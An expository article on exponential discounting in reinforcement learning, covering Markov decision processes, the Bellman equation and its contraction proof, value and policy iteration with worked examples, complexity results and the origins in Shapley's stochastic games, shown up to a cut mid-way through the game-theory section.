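# Exponential discounting of future rewards in reinforcement learning and its origins in Shapley's stochastic games

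## Markov decision processes and the discounted sum of rewards

Exponential discounting is the standard way of adding up rewards over time in reinforcement learning, the part of computer science in which programs learn to act by trial and error. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ (gamma) is at least 0 and less than 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts for 1 now, 0.9 a step from now, 0.81 two steps from now and about 0.35 ten steps from now. Economists apply the same rule to money and consumption, and the mathematician Lloyd Shapley used an equivalent rule in a 1953 paper on games that could end at any step.

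### States, actions and policies

A Markov decision process models one decision maker, called the agent. At each step, the agent is in a state x, takes an action a, receives a number called the reward, and moves to a next state y. The reward and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. We write P(y | x, a) for the probability of moving to y and r(x, a) for the reward, or for its average if the reward is random.

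Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) illustrates Markov decision processes with an office robot that collects empty soda cans. The robot has two states, battery high and battery low. It can search for cans or wait for someone to bring it one, and when the battery is low it can also return to its base and recharge. Searching brings in more cans than waiting but may take the battery from high to low. Searching on a low battery may drain it completely, in which case somebody has to rescue the robot and the reward is −3.

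The robot's state is its battery level. Under the Markov property, the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto's chapter on the subject, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, treats this property as a requirement on how the modeller describes the state. If an old battery drains faster than a new one, the modeller has to include the battery's age in the state.

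A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is stationary if the choice depends only on the current state. "Search when the battery is high, recharge when it is low" is a stationary policy. Once the policy is fixed, the model produces a stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, …, which is usually random. To compare policies, we need a way to turn each stream into a single number.

### Why the plain total fails

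Total reward is the obvious way to score a policy. It works well when the activity ends by itself, as a game of chess or a trip through a maze does, but it fails for activities with no natural last step, such as running a chemical plant. A policy that earns 1 per step forever and a policy that earns 2 per step forever both have an infinite total, so comparing totals doesn't show that the second is better.

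The same thing happens in one of the textbook's standard problems, balancing a pole on a moving cart. If each step with the pole upright gives a reward of 1, every controller that never drops the pole gets an infinite total reward, however clumsily it balances.

An undiscounted sum of rewards can lead to a bad plan even when every total is finite. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) gives an example in which the decision maker can either wait, which earns nothing, or collect a reward, which it can do only once. The reward at step k is (k−1)/k, which starts at 0 and rises towards 1. With a deadline, the best plan is to wait and collect at the last step. As the deadline goes to infinity, this plan becomes waiting forever, which earns nothing. Discounting removes the problem. With γ = 0.9, the discounted reward for collecting at step k is 0.9^(k−1) × (k−1)/k, which is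 highest at step 4, at about 0.55.

One could instead fix a horizon and add up rewards over only the next h steps. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, in their 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning*, call this the easiest objective to think about, but note that we often do not know how long the decision maker will last. A fixed horizon also makes the best action depend on how many steps are left. Giving up reward now for more later may be worthwhile with a thousand steps left but not with one, so the best policy is generally not stationary. An infinite horizon avoids this because the future looks the same from a given state at any time. The lecture notes *Infinite horizon MDPs* (2024) give this as a reason to use the infinite-horizon model even for systems that run for a long but finite time, because the optimal policy should be simpler to carry out.

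### The discounted return

The discounted return is the sum of all future rewards, each multiplied by γ raised to its delay:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Some books number the rewards from 1 and write each exponent as one less than the reward's index, so the sum is the same and the immediate reward still has weight 1.

This infinite sum has a finite value, and the proof takes a few lines. Start with the weights alone and add up the first n of them:

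S = 1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(n−1)

Multiply both sides by γ and subtract the result from S. Everything cancels except the first and last terms, which leaves (1−γ)S = 1 − γ^n, so

S = (1 − γ^n)/(1 − γ)

As n grows, γ^n shrinks to zero, so the geometric sum S approaches 1/(1−γ). Let Rmax be the largest absolute value any reward can have. Each term of the return is at most γ^t × Rmax in absolute value, so the return lies between −Rmax/(1−γ) and Rmax/(1−γ). A reward of Rmax at every step gives exactly the upper limit, so the bound can't be tightened without knowing more about the rewards.

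The bound requires rewards of limited size. If the reward started at 1 and doubled at every step, the terms of the sum would be (2γ)^t, and the return would be infinite for any γ of 0.5 or more.

Discounting also keeps a sum over past rewards bounded. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, study systems that allocate resources and have to remember what each person has already received. A plain running total can grow by the maximum benefit at every step, so the set of states a learning program must handle grows without limit. If the system multiplies the old total by a discount factor before adding each new benefit, the total never exceeds the maximum benefit divided by one minus that factor.

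The return of a policy usually depends on chance, so comparisons use its average. The value of a state under a policy π is the expected discounted return from that state when the decision maker follows π:

V^π(x) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | start in x, follow π]

The optimal value of a state is the highest value that any policy achieves from that state. In a model with finitely many states and actions, at least one policy achieves the optimal value from every state. The Bellman equation relates each state's value to the values of the states that can follow it, and can be used to find such a policy.

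### How far ahead the objective looks

The weights sum to 1/(1−γ), which is called the effective horizon. It is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 steps at γ = 0.99. The name comes from a comparison with a fixed horizon, in which 10 steps at full weight also have a total weight of 10.

The horizon 1/(1 − γ) is only a rough cutoff. By the formula for S above, the first n steps carry a share 1 − γ^n of the total weight. The first 10 steps carry 65 percent at γ = 0.9, and the first 100 carry 63 percent at γ = 0.99, so more than a third of the weight lies beyond the horizon in both cases. A stricter cutoff is the number of steps after which later rewards can change the return by at most 1 percent of its maximum, which is 44 steps at γ = 0.9 and 459 at γ = 0.99.

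The half-life, the delay after which a reward counts half as much as an immediate one, is often easier to picture. Solving γ^t = 1/2 gives t = ln(1/2)/ln γ, which is about 6.6 steps at γ = 0.9 and 69 at γ = 0.99. Terminology varies, and Hutter calls the half-life the "effective horizon" and 1/(1−γ) the "quasi-horizon". At γ = 0.95 the two are 13.5 and 20 steps, which fits Hutter's remark that an agent with this setting plans no further than about 10 to 20 steps ahead.

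All of these are counts of steps, so their meaning in real time depends on how long a step lasts. Murphy (2024) notes in *Reinforcement Learning* that γ = 0.95 corresponds to 2 seconds if each step takes a tenth of a second. With daily steps, the same γ would correspond to 20 days.

In one training run of OpenAI Five, a team of five neural networks that played the video game Dota 2, OpenAI (2018) raised γ from 0.998 to 0.9997, which it described as a change in half-life from 46 seconds to five minutes. The program acted on every fourth frame of a game running at 30 frames a second, or 7.5 steps a second, so at γ = 0.998 a reward's weight halves in about 346 steps, or 46 seconds. An average game lasted 45 minutes, or about 20,000 steps. Even at the higher setting, a reward on the last step had only about a quarter of one percent of its full weight when valued from the first step.

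### The near choice and the far choice

Whether a given horizon is long enough depends on the rewards after it, as a small example shows. In a start state, the decision maker chooses between two options and cannot switch later. The near option gives a reward of 1 at every step, beginning immediately. The far option gives 0 for three steps and then 2 at every step. This is a Markov decision process with deterministic transitions and five states: the start, a state where the 1s repeat, two waiting states, and a state where the 2s repeat.

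The near choice is worth 1 + γ + γ² + …, which is 1/(1−γ). The far choice is worth 2γ³ + 2γ⁴ + 2γ⁵ + …, which is 2γ³ times the same series, or 2γ³/(1−γ). The far choice is therefore worth more when 2γ³ is greater than 1, which happens when γ is above about 0.794.

| γ | Value of near (equal to the effective horizon) | Value of far | Half-life in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.794 | 4.85 | 4.85 | 3 |
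| 0.9 | 10 | 14.58 | 6.6 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 194.06 | 69 |

The states, rewards and transitions are the same in every row, so the optimal behaviour changes only because γ does. At γ = 0.5 the near choice is worth four times as much as the far one, although the far choice has the larger undiscounted total from the seventh step onwards and its lead keeps growing.

The two choices tie at γ = 0.794 because the half-life is then three steps, the length of the wait. For any wait, an income twice as large is worth waiting for if the wait is shorter than the half-life. At γ = 0.9, the far choice is still better with a six-step wait (2 × 0.9⁶ = 1.06) but worse with a seven-step wait (2 × 0.9⁷ = 0.96). Raising γ to 0.99 only extends the limit to 68 steps. Hutter notes that for every effective horizon, some task needs a longer one, and that a horizon of 5 is enough for tic-tac-toe but far too short for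 chess.

We can also work out the values on the far path backward from its end, at γ = 0.9. The state where the 2s repeat has value 2/(1−0.9) = 20. One step earlier the value is 0.9 × 20 = 18, a step before that it is 16.2, and at the start it is 14.58. The two waiting states give no reward but still have high values. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes a similar practical case. A drone serving as a flying radio mast earns reward while it hovers over a crowd of users, but with a low battery it may do better to leave, earn less for a while and recharge.

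The best choice also changes with γ in other textbook examples. An exercise in Sutton and Barto compares a loop that gives rewards of 1 and then 0 with one that gives 0 and then 2, both repeating. The second loop is better when 2γ is greater than 1, so the two tie at γ = 0.5. Kaelbling and colleagues compare three paths that give rewards of 2, 10 and 11 per step after waits of two, five and six steps. At γ = 0.9 their discounted sums are 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5, so the second path is slightly better than the third. The third is best once γ passes 0.91, and the first is best at γ = 0.2.

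Discounting also favours speed. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for escaping from a maze and nothing otherwise. Without discounting, every escape scores 1 however long it takes, so the total reward doesn't favour a faster escape. In Murphy's example with γ = 0.99, reaching such a reward in 15 steps is worth 0.86 and reaching it in 17 is worth 0.84. A designer could also encourage speed without discounting by giving the robot a reward of −1 for every step it spends in the maze, so wanting speed is not by itself a reason to discount.

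Weights other than powers of γ can also keep the sum finite. Hutter's examples include 1/(k(k+1)) for the k-th reward. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) traces the discounting formula to a 1937 model by the economist Paul Samuelson, while Shapley came to his version through games that might stop.

Kaelbling and colleagues say γ can be read as an interest rate, the probability of living another step, or a mathematical trick to keep the sum finite. These readings would lead to different ways of choosing γ. An interest rate could come from a bank and a survival probability from a repair log, but a mathematical trick has no correct value to look up. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) calls the discounted sum a "particularly simple and elegant" way to keep values bounded, and adds that one should check whether discounting is appropriate to the problem at all.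 That check can change the answer in the near-and-far example, where γ values of 0.75 and 0.85 lead to opposite choices.

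## The Bellman equation and why discounted values exist

### Splitting off the first reward

The discounted return contains a copy of itself. Take γ out of every term after the first:

G = r₀ + γ(r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

The bracket is the discounted return of the same process started one step later. Averaging both sides over everything that can happen gives the Bellman equation for a fixed stationary policy π, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

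V^π(x) = r(x, π(x)) + γ Σ_y P(y | x, π(x)) V^π(y)

Here π(x) is the action the policy picks in state x, and Σ_y sums over all possible next states y. The bracket becomes V^π(y) because the process is Markov and π is stationary, so once the process is in y, neither the probabilities nor the policy depends on how it got there.

There is one such equation for each state, and one unknown for each state. Take the can-collecting robot again and give it some numbers. Searching on a high battery brings in 2 cans on average and leaves the battery high with probability 0.8. On a low battery the robot goes back to recharge, which earns nothing and makes the battery high again. At γ = 0.9 the two equations are

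V(high) = 2 + 0.9 × (0.8 V(high) + 0.2 V(low))

V(low) = 0 + 0.9 × V(high)

Putting the second line into the first gives V(high) = 2/0.118, or about 16.95, and then V(low) is about 15.25.

With many states it is easier to write the whole system at once. Let V and r be columns with one entry per state, and let P be the table of transition probabilities under the policy, with one row per current state. Then V = r + γPV, which rearranges to (I − γP)V = r, where I is the identity matrix. So

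V = (I − γP)^(−1) r

This formula requires I − γP to have an inverse. Neyman proves that it does in *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games*, using the same cancellation that sums a geometric series. Multiplying I − γP by I + γP + γ²P² + … + γ^n P^n cancels everything except I − γ^(n+1) P^(n+1). The entries of P^(n+1) are probabilities, so they never exceed 1, and γ^(n+1) P^(n+1) tends to zero as n grows. The inverse is therefore the infinite sum I + γP + γ²P² + ….

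The entry in row x, column y of P^t is the probability of being in y t steps after starting in x. The same entry of the inverse is therefore the expected number of visits to y, with a visit after t steps weighted by γ^t. Starting from a high battery, the robot makes an expected 8.47 discounted visits to the high state and 1.53 to the low state. These add up to 10, the effective horizon, and 8.47 visits at 2 cans each give the 16.95 found above, up to rounding.

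### The optimality equation

To find the best policy we replace the fixed action with the best one:

V*(x) = max over a of [ r(x, a) + γ Σ_y P(y | x, a) V*(y) ]

This is the Bellman optimality equation. The maximum makes it nonlinear, so we can no longer solve it by inverting a matrix. It is also not yet obvious that the equation has a solution, that the solution is unique, or that it is the highest value a policy can achieve.

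Checking a candidate solution is easy, though. Suppose the robot can also wait, which earns 1 and leaves the battery as it is, or search on a low battery. Searching on a low battery has a 0.6 probability of bringing in 2 cans and leaving the battery low. With probability 0.4, the battery runs out, the reward is −3 and rescuers recharge the robot. If the next state is worth 16.95 with a high battery and 15.25 with a low one, then on a high battery searching gives 16.95 and waiting gives 1 + 0.9 × 16.95 = 16.25. On a low battery, recharging gives 15.25, waiting 14.73 and searching 14.34. In both states the maximum equals the value we started with, so these values solve the optimality equation.

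### Why the optimality map shrinks distances

Write T for the map that takes any guess v at the values and returns the right-hand side of the optimality equation:

(Tv)(x) = max over a of [ r(x, a) + γ Σ_y P(y | x, a) v(y) ]

A solution is a guess that T leaves unchanged. The distance d between two guesses v and w is the largest absolute difference between them in any state. Neyman's proof that Tv and Tw are at most γd apart uses two properties of T.

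T preserves order. If v is at least as large as w in every state, then Tv is at least as large as Tw in every state, because replacing w with v never lowers any option inside the maximum.

T also discounts constants. If we add the same number c to v in every state, the average over next states rises by c. The value of each option then rises by γc, and so does the maximum, so T(v + c) = Tv + γc.

The proof then runs as follows.

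1. By the definition of d, w ≤ v + d in every state.
2. Apply T to both sides. Order is preserved, so Tw ≤ T(v + d).
3. Pull out the constant: Tw ≤ Tv + γd.
4. Swap v and w in steps 1 to 3 to get Tv ≤ Tw + γd.
5. Lines 3 and 4 together mean that Tv and Tw differ by at most γd in any state.

So T is a contraction with factor γ. Shapley's 1953 paper has an earlier version of this argument for two players. For the robot, the guesses v = (0, 0) and w = (10, 0), with the high state listed first, are 10 apart. Applying T gives (2, 1) and (10, 9), which are 8 apart, within the theorem's bound of 9.

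The Bellman equation has at most one solution. Suppose two solutions are a distance d apart. Applying T leaves both unchanged, so they are still d apart. Because T is a contraction, they must also be at most γd apart. Since γ is less than 1, d must be 0, so the two solutions are the same.

To show that T has a fixed point, we can apply it repeatedly to any guess v₀, so that v₁ = Tv₀, v₂ = Tv₁ and so on. If the first application moves the guess by a distance m, the second moves it by at most γm and the third by at most γ²m. After k applications, the remaining moves add up to at most γ^k × m/(1−γ), which goes to zero as k grows. The guesses therefore converge to a limit, which T leaves unchanged. This is Banach's fixed-point theorem applied to values. The same argument works for a single policy, whose Bellman equation has no maximum.

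The argument also bounds the error of a guess v without knowing V*. If applying T to v changes no entry by more than e, then v is within e/(1−γ) of V*. *Infinite horizon MDPs* derives this bound and another on the value lost by acting on a guess. If a guess is within d of V*, a policy that picks the action that looks best in each state according to that guess loses at most 2γd/(1−γ) compared with the best policy. For d = 0.01, the maximum loss is 0.18 at γ = 0.9 but 1.98 at γ = 0.99.

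### Why remembering the past does not help

So far V* is only the solution of the Bellman equation. The next step is to prove that it is the highest expected discounted return any policy can achieve, even one that uses the full history, changes over time and randomizes its actions.

Choose in each state an action that attains the maximum in the optimality equation. With finitely many actions there always is one. This defines a stationary, non-random policy σ. Now take any rival policy τ, which may look at the whole history before acting. Whatever the history, the rival's next action is one of the options inside the maximum (or a random mix of them), so

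expected reward now + γ × expected V* of the next state ≤ V* of the current state

Multiply the inequality for step t by γ^t, average over all histories and add up the first k of them. Each V* term except the first and last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and what remains is

expected discounted reward over k steps ≤ V*(x) − γ^k × (expected V* of the state at step k)

As k grows, the last term disappears because V* is bounded, so the rival's value from x is at most V*(x). For σ every inequality is an equality, so the value of σ is exactly V*(x) from every starting state x.

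The history can be ignored because the rewards and transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action. If they also depended on the battery's age and the state omitted it, a robot with a memory could do better than one that used only the current state, and the proof would fail at its first inequality.

Neyman credits the theorem to David Blackwell. In *Discrete Dynamic Programming* (1962), Blackwell described someone who observes a system once a day, chooses from a finite set of actions, and discounts income n days away by a factor of γ^n (β^n in his notation). He credited the discounted case to a book by Ronald Howard. Blackwell's 1965 paper on discounted dynamic programming extended the theory to infinite sets of states. In practice, the theorem greatly reduces the number of policies to search. A robot with ten states and three actions in each has 3^10 = 59,049 stationary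 non-random policies, and one of them is optimal among the infinitely many history-dependent plans.

### Value iteration on the near and far choice

Value iteration runs the existence proof as a program. It starts from a guess, usually zero, and applies T until the values stop changing much. Each application is called a sweep because it updates every state.

In the near-and-far example, the near option gives a reward of 1 at every step, and the far option gives nothing for three steps and then 2 at every step. The table shows the results of value iteration at γ = 0.9.

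| Sweep | Start | First waiting state | Second waiting state | State with the 2s | State with the 1s | Better choice at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | near |
| 3 | 2.71 | 1.62 | 3.42 | 5.42 | 2.71 | near |
| 7 | 5.22 | 6.63 | 8.43 | 10.43 | 5.22 | near |
| 8 | 5.97 | 7.59 | 9.39 | 11.39 | 5.70 | far |
| 20 | 12.15 | 13.77 | 15.57 | 17.57 | 8.78 | far |
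| 73 | 14.57 | 16.19 | 17.99 | 19.99 | 10.00 | far |
| Exact | 14.58 | 16.20 | 18.00 | 20.00 | 10.00 | far |

After k sweeps from zero, each number is the best discounted total over the next k steps. The near choice is therefore correct in the early rows, since the 2s can't be reached in only three steps. Each sweep carries the effect of the 2s back one more state, and the far choice overtakes the near one on the eighth sweep.

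The contraction bound says that the error after k sweeps is at most γ^k times the initial error. Starting from zero, the initial error is the largest value, which is 20. The error is therefore below 0.01 once 20 × 0.9^k is, which takes 73 sweeps. At γ = 0.99 the largest value is 200, and the same calculation gives 986 sweeps. Both counts are the minimum for this example. At γ = 0.9, the state with the 2s has an error of exactly 20 × 0.9^k, which is still 0.0102 after 72 sweeps.

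The decision becomes correct long before the values do, after 8 sweeps at γ = 0.9 and 7 at γ = 0.99. A decision depends on differences between values, which often converge faster than the values themselves. *Discounting, Ergodicity and Convergence for Markov Decision Processes* analyses this for models with finitely many states and a unique optimal policy, where values converge at the rate γ^k and their differences at about (γλ)^k. Here λ is the size of the second-largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix under the optimal policy, and roughly measures how slowly the influence of the starting state fades.

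The robot's starting state quickly loses its influence on where the robot is later (λ is 0.2), so the error in the difference between the values is multiplied by about 0.18 per sweep instead of 0.9. After four sweeps from zero, the values are 6.15 and 4.45, around a third of what they should be, but the gap between them is 1.696, against a true gap of 1.695. The differences don't converge faster in the near-and-far example, because a process that ends in the state with the 1s never reaches the state with the 2s, so λ is 1.

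A sweep needs the full list of probabilities and rewards. Reinforcement learning programs usually don't have one, and update only the current state, using the reward and next state they observe. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes both approaches as ways of solving the Bellman equation. The guaranteed bound on the error shrinks by a constant factor with each full sweep, but more slowly with sampled updates.

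### Policy iteration

Policy iteration improves a policy rather than an estimate of the values. It evaluates the current policy exactly by solving the linear system for its values, then switches every state to the action that looks best given those values. It repeats these two steps until the policy stops changing.

The robot starts with the policy of always waiting, which is worth 1/(1−0.9) = 10 in both states. Searching on a high battery would give 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11, so the high state switches to searching. On a low battery, recharging and searching would each give 9, so the robot keeps waiting there. The new policy is worth 13.57 on a high battery and 10 on a low one. Recharging on a low battery would now give 0.9 × 13.57 = 12.21, which is better than waiting, so the low state switches to recharging. The third policy is the one worth 16.95 and 15.25. Its values solve the optimality equation,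 so the method stops.

Switching actions never lowers the value of any state. The new actions are chosen so that taking them for one step and then returning to the old policy is at least as good as the old policy in every state. By the order property, taking them for two steps is at least as good as for one, and so on up to taking them forever. If no state can be improved, the values solve the optimality equation and the policy is optimal. The method ends because there are finitely many policies and none can recur after it has been improved on.

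That guarantees little about speed, since 100 states with ten actions each give 10^100 policies. The contraction gives a much better bound. An action's shortfall is the amount lost by taking it once and acting optimally afterwards. In any state, a policy loses at least the shortfall of the action it takes there, and at most its largest shortfall across all states divided by 1−γ, since it can lose that much at every step.

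Let D be the largest shortfall in the starting policy, and let x be the state where it occurs. The starting policy loses at most D/(1−γ) in any state. Each round of policy iteration does at least as well as a sweep of value iteration from the same values, so it multiplies the largest loss by γ or less. After k rounds the loss is at most γ^k × D/(1−γ). Once γ^k is below 1−γ, the loss is smaller than D, so no later policy can use the starting policy's action in x, because taking that action loses at least D even if every later action is optimal. At γ = 0.9 this takes 22 rounds, and at γ = 0.99 it takes 459.

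So at γ = 0.9, policy iteration rules out at least one action in one state for good every 22 rounds. With 100 states and 1,000 state-action pairs, it can rule out at most 900 pairs, which limits it to 19,800 rounds. This is the worst case; the robot needed two switches.

This bound does not depend on the size of the rewards or the number of digits in them. An algorithm is strongly polynomial if the number of additions, multiplications and comparisons it performs is at most a fixed power of the size of the model, here the number of states and actions, however many digits the model's numbers have. Yinyu Ye proved in 2011 that policy iteration is strongly polynomial when γ is fixed. Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, give the theorem for both Howard's policy iteration, described above, which updates all states at once, and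 Dantzig's rule. Dantzig's rule, borrowed from linear programming, changes the action only in the state with the largest available improvement and then evaluates the policy again.

### When γ is part of the problem

The condition "when γ is fixed" matters because the bound contains 1/(1−γ), which can be very large even when γ has few digits. For example, γ = 0.999999 has six decimal digits and an effective horizon of a million steps, and each additional 9 multiplies the horizon by ten. If γ is one of the inputs, like the rewards, the bound grows exponentially with the length of the input.

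This is a weakness of Howard's method. Zhong and Ye built models with no randomness and at most two actions per state on which it takes a number of rounds exponential in the number of states. The method passes through policies that represent 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on in binary, in that order. Zhong and Ye chose the rewards so that changing the lowest 0 digit to 1 gains more than resetting the digits below it to 0 loses. The construction needs γ so close to 1 that 1−γ is smaller than 1/4^N for N states. Ian Post and Ye had shown in 2015 that Dantzig's rule is strongly polynomial on these deterministic models for every γ, so changing one state's action at a time can be exponentially faster than improving every state at once.

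There was always another route. An optimal value function is also the solution of a linear program, a problem of minimising a sum subject to linear inequalities. Minimise the sum of V(x) over all states, subject to

V(x) ≥ r(x, a) + γ Σ_y P(y | x, a) V(y) for every state x and action a

Any V that meets these conditions is at least as large as V*, and V* itself meets them, so V* is the smallest such V. Huiberts's *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* explains that since Khachiyan's work on the ellipsoid method, computer scientists have had algorithms that solve linear programs in time polynomial in the size of the input, including its number of digits. These algorithms work for Markov decision processes with any γ, but the number of arithmetic operations may grow with the number of digits.

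In June 2026, *Randomization for Faster Exact Optimization of Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2026) listed strongly polynomial algorithms independent of γ only for models without randomness, and called the existence of a strongly polynomial algorithm for general linear programs an outstanding open problem. OpenAI settled it on 24 November 2026 with such an algorithm, which Kalai (2026) discusses with related results in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*. Because γ enters the linear program for a finite discounted Markov decision process only as a coefficient, the algorithm solves every such process in strongly polynomial time, whatever the value of γ. Howard's method remains exponential in the worst case.

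Some related models, such as robust Markov decision processes, are harder. In these, the decision maker knows only a range for the transition probabilities and plans for the worst ones in it. *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives strongly polynomial methods for them at a fixed γ. With γ as an input, a compact linear program for every such model would also yield a polynomial-time algorithm for parity games, a famously difficult problem from program verification. In October 2026 that was a reason to doubt that such programs could be found. It is a weaker reason now, because Kalai also reports a polynomial-time algorithm for two-player zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information, and parity games can be translated into these.

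### What goes wrong without each premise

The proofs used three assumptions: γ is below 1, rewards are bounded, and some action attains the maximum. For each assumption, there is a simple example in which it fails.

When γ = 1, adding any constant to a solution of V = r + PV gives another solution, because averaging a constant over next states returns the same constant. If there is a single state that gives a reward of 1 at every step, the equation becomes V = 1 + V, which has no solution. Applying T still never increases the largest difference between two guesses, but it is no longer guaranteed to shrink it.

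Without discounting, acting greedily on the optimal values can still fail. Suppose that in one state you can either stay, for a reward of 0, or leave, for a reward of 1, after which nothing more happens. At γ = 1 the optimality equation is V = max(V, 1), and every number from 1 upwards solves it. The true optimal value is 1, but at V = 1 staying and leaving look equally good, so a greedy decision maker may stay forever and earn nothing. At γ = 0.9 the equation is V = max(0.9V, 1), whose only solution is 1, and leaving is the only greedy action. Blackwell called the undiscounted case "substantially more difficult" than the discounted one.

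If the reward doubles at every step, the return is infinite for any γ of 0.5 or more. Suppose state n pays 2^n and leads to state n+1. At γ = 0.6, the Bellman equation is V(n) = 2^n + 0.6 V(n+1), which still has a finite solution, V(n) = −5 × 2^n, because 2^n − 0.6 × 5 × 2^(n+1) = 2^n − 6 × 2^n = −5 × 2^n. This solution can't be the true value, since it is negative and every reward is positive. At γ = 0.4, the weights shrink fast enough to keep the return finite, and the equation gives the correct value, 5 × 2^n.

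The Bellman equation can have wrong solutions even when all rewards are zero. *Infinite horizon MDPs* uses an example from Dimitri Bertsekas in which the state is a number s from 0 upwards and moves to s/γ at every step. The true value is 0 everywhere, yet V(s) = αs solves the Bellman equation for any number α, since γ × αs/γ = αs. This doesn't contradict Banach's theorem, which guarantees a single solution among bounded functions, because αs is unbounded unless α is 0. With finitely many states every function is bounded, so neither example can arise.

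Finally, suppose there is a single state and infinitely many actions, numbered 1, 2, 3, …, where action n pays 1 − 1/n. Each action pays less than the next. At γ = 0.9 no policy earns 10, but some policies come as close to 10 as you like. Choosing action 1,000 every time, for example, earns 9.99.

This failure is the mildest. If we replace the maximum with the least upper bound, T is still a contraction with a unique fixed point, which is 10. A stationary policy that comes within δ of the bound in each state loses at most δ per step, or δ/(1−γ) in total. Blackwell showed in 1965 that, with bounded rewards, an optimal stationary policy exists when there are finitely many actions, and stationary policies arbitrarily close to optimal exist when there are countably infinitely many.

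### Discount factors that vary

The contraction proof does not require γ to be the same for every state and action. Suppose that taking action a in state x multiplies the weight of all later rewards by γ(x, a). The weight on a reward t steps away is then the product of the t factors along the way. If all the factors are below a common limit less than 1, such as 0.95, the same proof works with that limit in place of γ.

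Economists also want to let some discount factors temporarily be 1 or more. Yeh (2024), in *Dynamic Programming with State-Action-Dependent Discounting*, gives a condition under which this is harmless, building on earlier work by John Stachurski and Junnan Zhang on factors that depend only on the state. The condition, which Yeh calls eventual discounting, is that for every policy there is some number of steps n for which the expected product of the next n factors is below 1 from every starting state. A single step may increase the differences between values, as long as enough consecutive steps together shrink them.

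The simplest example has two states that alternate, with a factor of 1.1 on leaving the first and 0.8 on leaving the second. Applying the Bellman map once can enlarge the difference between two value estimates by 10 percent. Applying it twice multiplies the difference by 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88, or about 0.94 per step (the square root of 0.88). The twice-applied map is therefore a contraction, and the Bellman equation again has a unique solution. If both states pay 1, their values are 17.5 and 15 (1 + 1.1 × 15 = 17.5 and 1 + 0.8 × 17.5 = 15).

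We can also get a contraction at every step by measuring distance differently. If we divide differences in the first state by 1.17 and leave those in the second unchanged, each application shrinks the largest of them by the same factor of 0.94. Yeh proves that, in general, eventual discounting gives a contraction under some weighted distance of this kind.

For random transitions, the condition is that the matrix formed by multiplying each row of P by its state's factor has a largest eigenvalue (spectral radius) below 1. An average factor below 1 is not enough. Suppose one state has a factor of 1.2 and another 0.7, and the process spends half its time in each, so the average is 0.95. If each step picks the next state with a coin toss, the spectral radius is 0.95 and the condition holds. If the process instead stays in its current state with probability 0.9, the radius is about 1.10. Runs in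 the first state are then long enough for the weights to grow faster than the second state shrinks them, and with a reward of 1 at every step the expected sum is infinite.

With finitely many states and actions, eventual discounting restores the standard results. The optimality equation has one solution, a stationary policy achieves it, and both value iteration and Howard's policy iteration find it. With infinitely many policies, checking the condition for each policy separately is not enough, so Yeh requires the shrinking to hold for the worst case over all policies together. The condition is also close to the weakest possible, since Yeh shows that, under some extra assumptions (a compact set of states and concave functions), a policy's value exists only if eventual discounting holds.

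## Shapley's stochastic games and the probability of stopping

### Two players and a game that can end at any step

A Markov decision process has one decision maker. In *Stochastic Games*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Shapley (1953) solved a version with two players who want opposite things. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call this model the first general dynamic model of a game.

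Shapley used the word "position" for what reinforcement learning calls a state, and wrote in the paper's opening sentence that "the play proceeds by steps from position to position" (reprinted in Neyman and Sorin, *Stochastic Games and Applications*, 2003). There are finitely many positions, and in each of them both players have finitely many choices. At every step the two players, whom we can call the row player and the column player, choose at the same time, neither knowing what the other will do. We write k for the current position, i for the row player's choice and j for the column player's choice.

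1. The column player pays the row player the amount a(k, i, j). If the amount is negative, the row player pays.
2. Play stops with probability s(k, i, j), or moves to position l with probability p(l | k, i, j).

For each position and pair of choices, the stop probability s(k, i, j) and the transition probabilities add up to 1. Shapley assumed that s(k, i, j) is always greater than 0, so the players can never guarantee that the game continues.

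These rules have no discount factor. Each payment counts in full whenever it arrives, and the players add up the payments until play stops. The row player tries to maximize the expected total, and the column player tries to minimize it. Krell notes in *The Work*, a set of summaries of Shapley's papers, that the choice that pays the most now may also end the game, so a player who always takes the best immediate payment may finish with a smaller total.

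### Why the total is finite

Let M be the largest payment in absolute value and s the smallest stop probability. Because there are only finitely many positions and choices, s is itself greater than 0. Play survives each step with probability at most 1−s, so it is still going t steps from now with probability at most (1−s)^t. The expected total is therefore, in absolute value, at most

M + (1−s)M + (1−s)²M + … = M/s

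This is the geometric series that gave the bound Rmax/(1−γ) on the discounted return, with 1−s in place of γ. If no payment exceeds 3 and no stop probability is below 0.1, the expected total is at most 30, whatever the players do. The probability that play goes on forever is 0, because (1−s)^t tends to 0.

### The value of a one-shot game

Shapley built the solution out of games that last a single round. Take a game with these payments to the row player:

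| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 2 |

If the row player is certain to pick row 1, the column player picks column 2 and pays nothing. Picking row 2 guarantees the row player at least 1, and picking column 2 ensures that the column player pays at most 2. Against an opponent who can predict their choice, the row player gets no more than 1 and the column player pays no less than 2.

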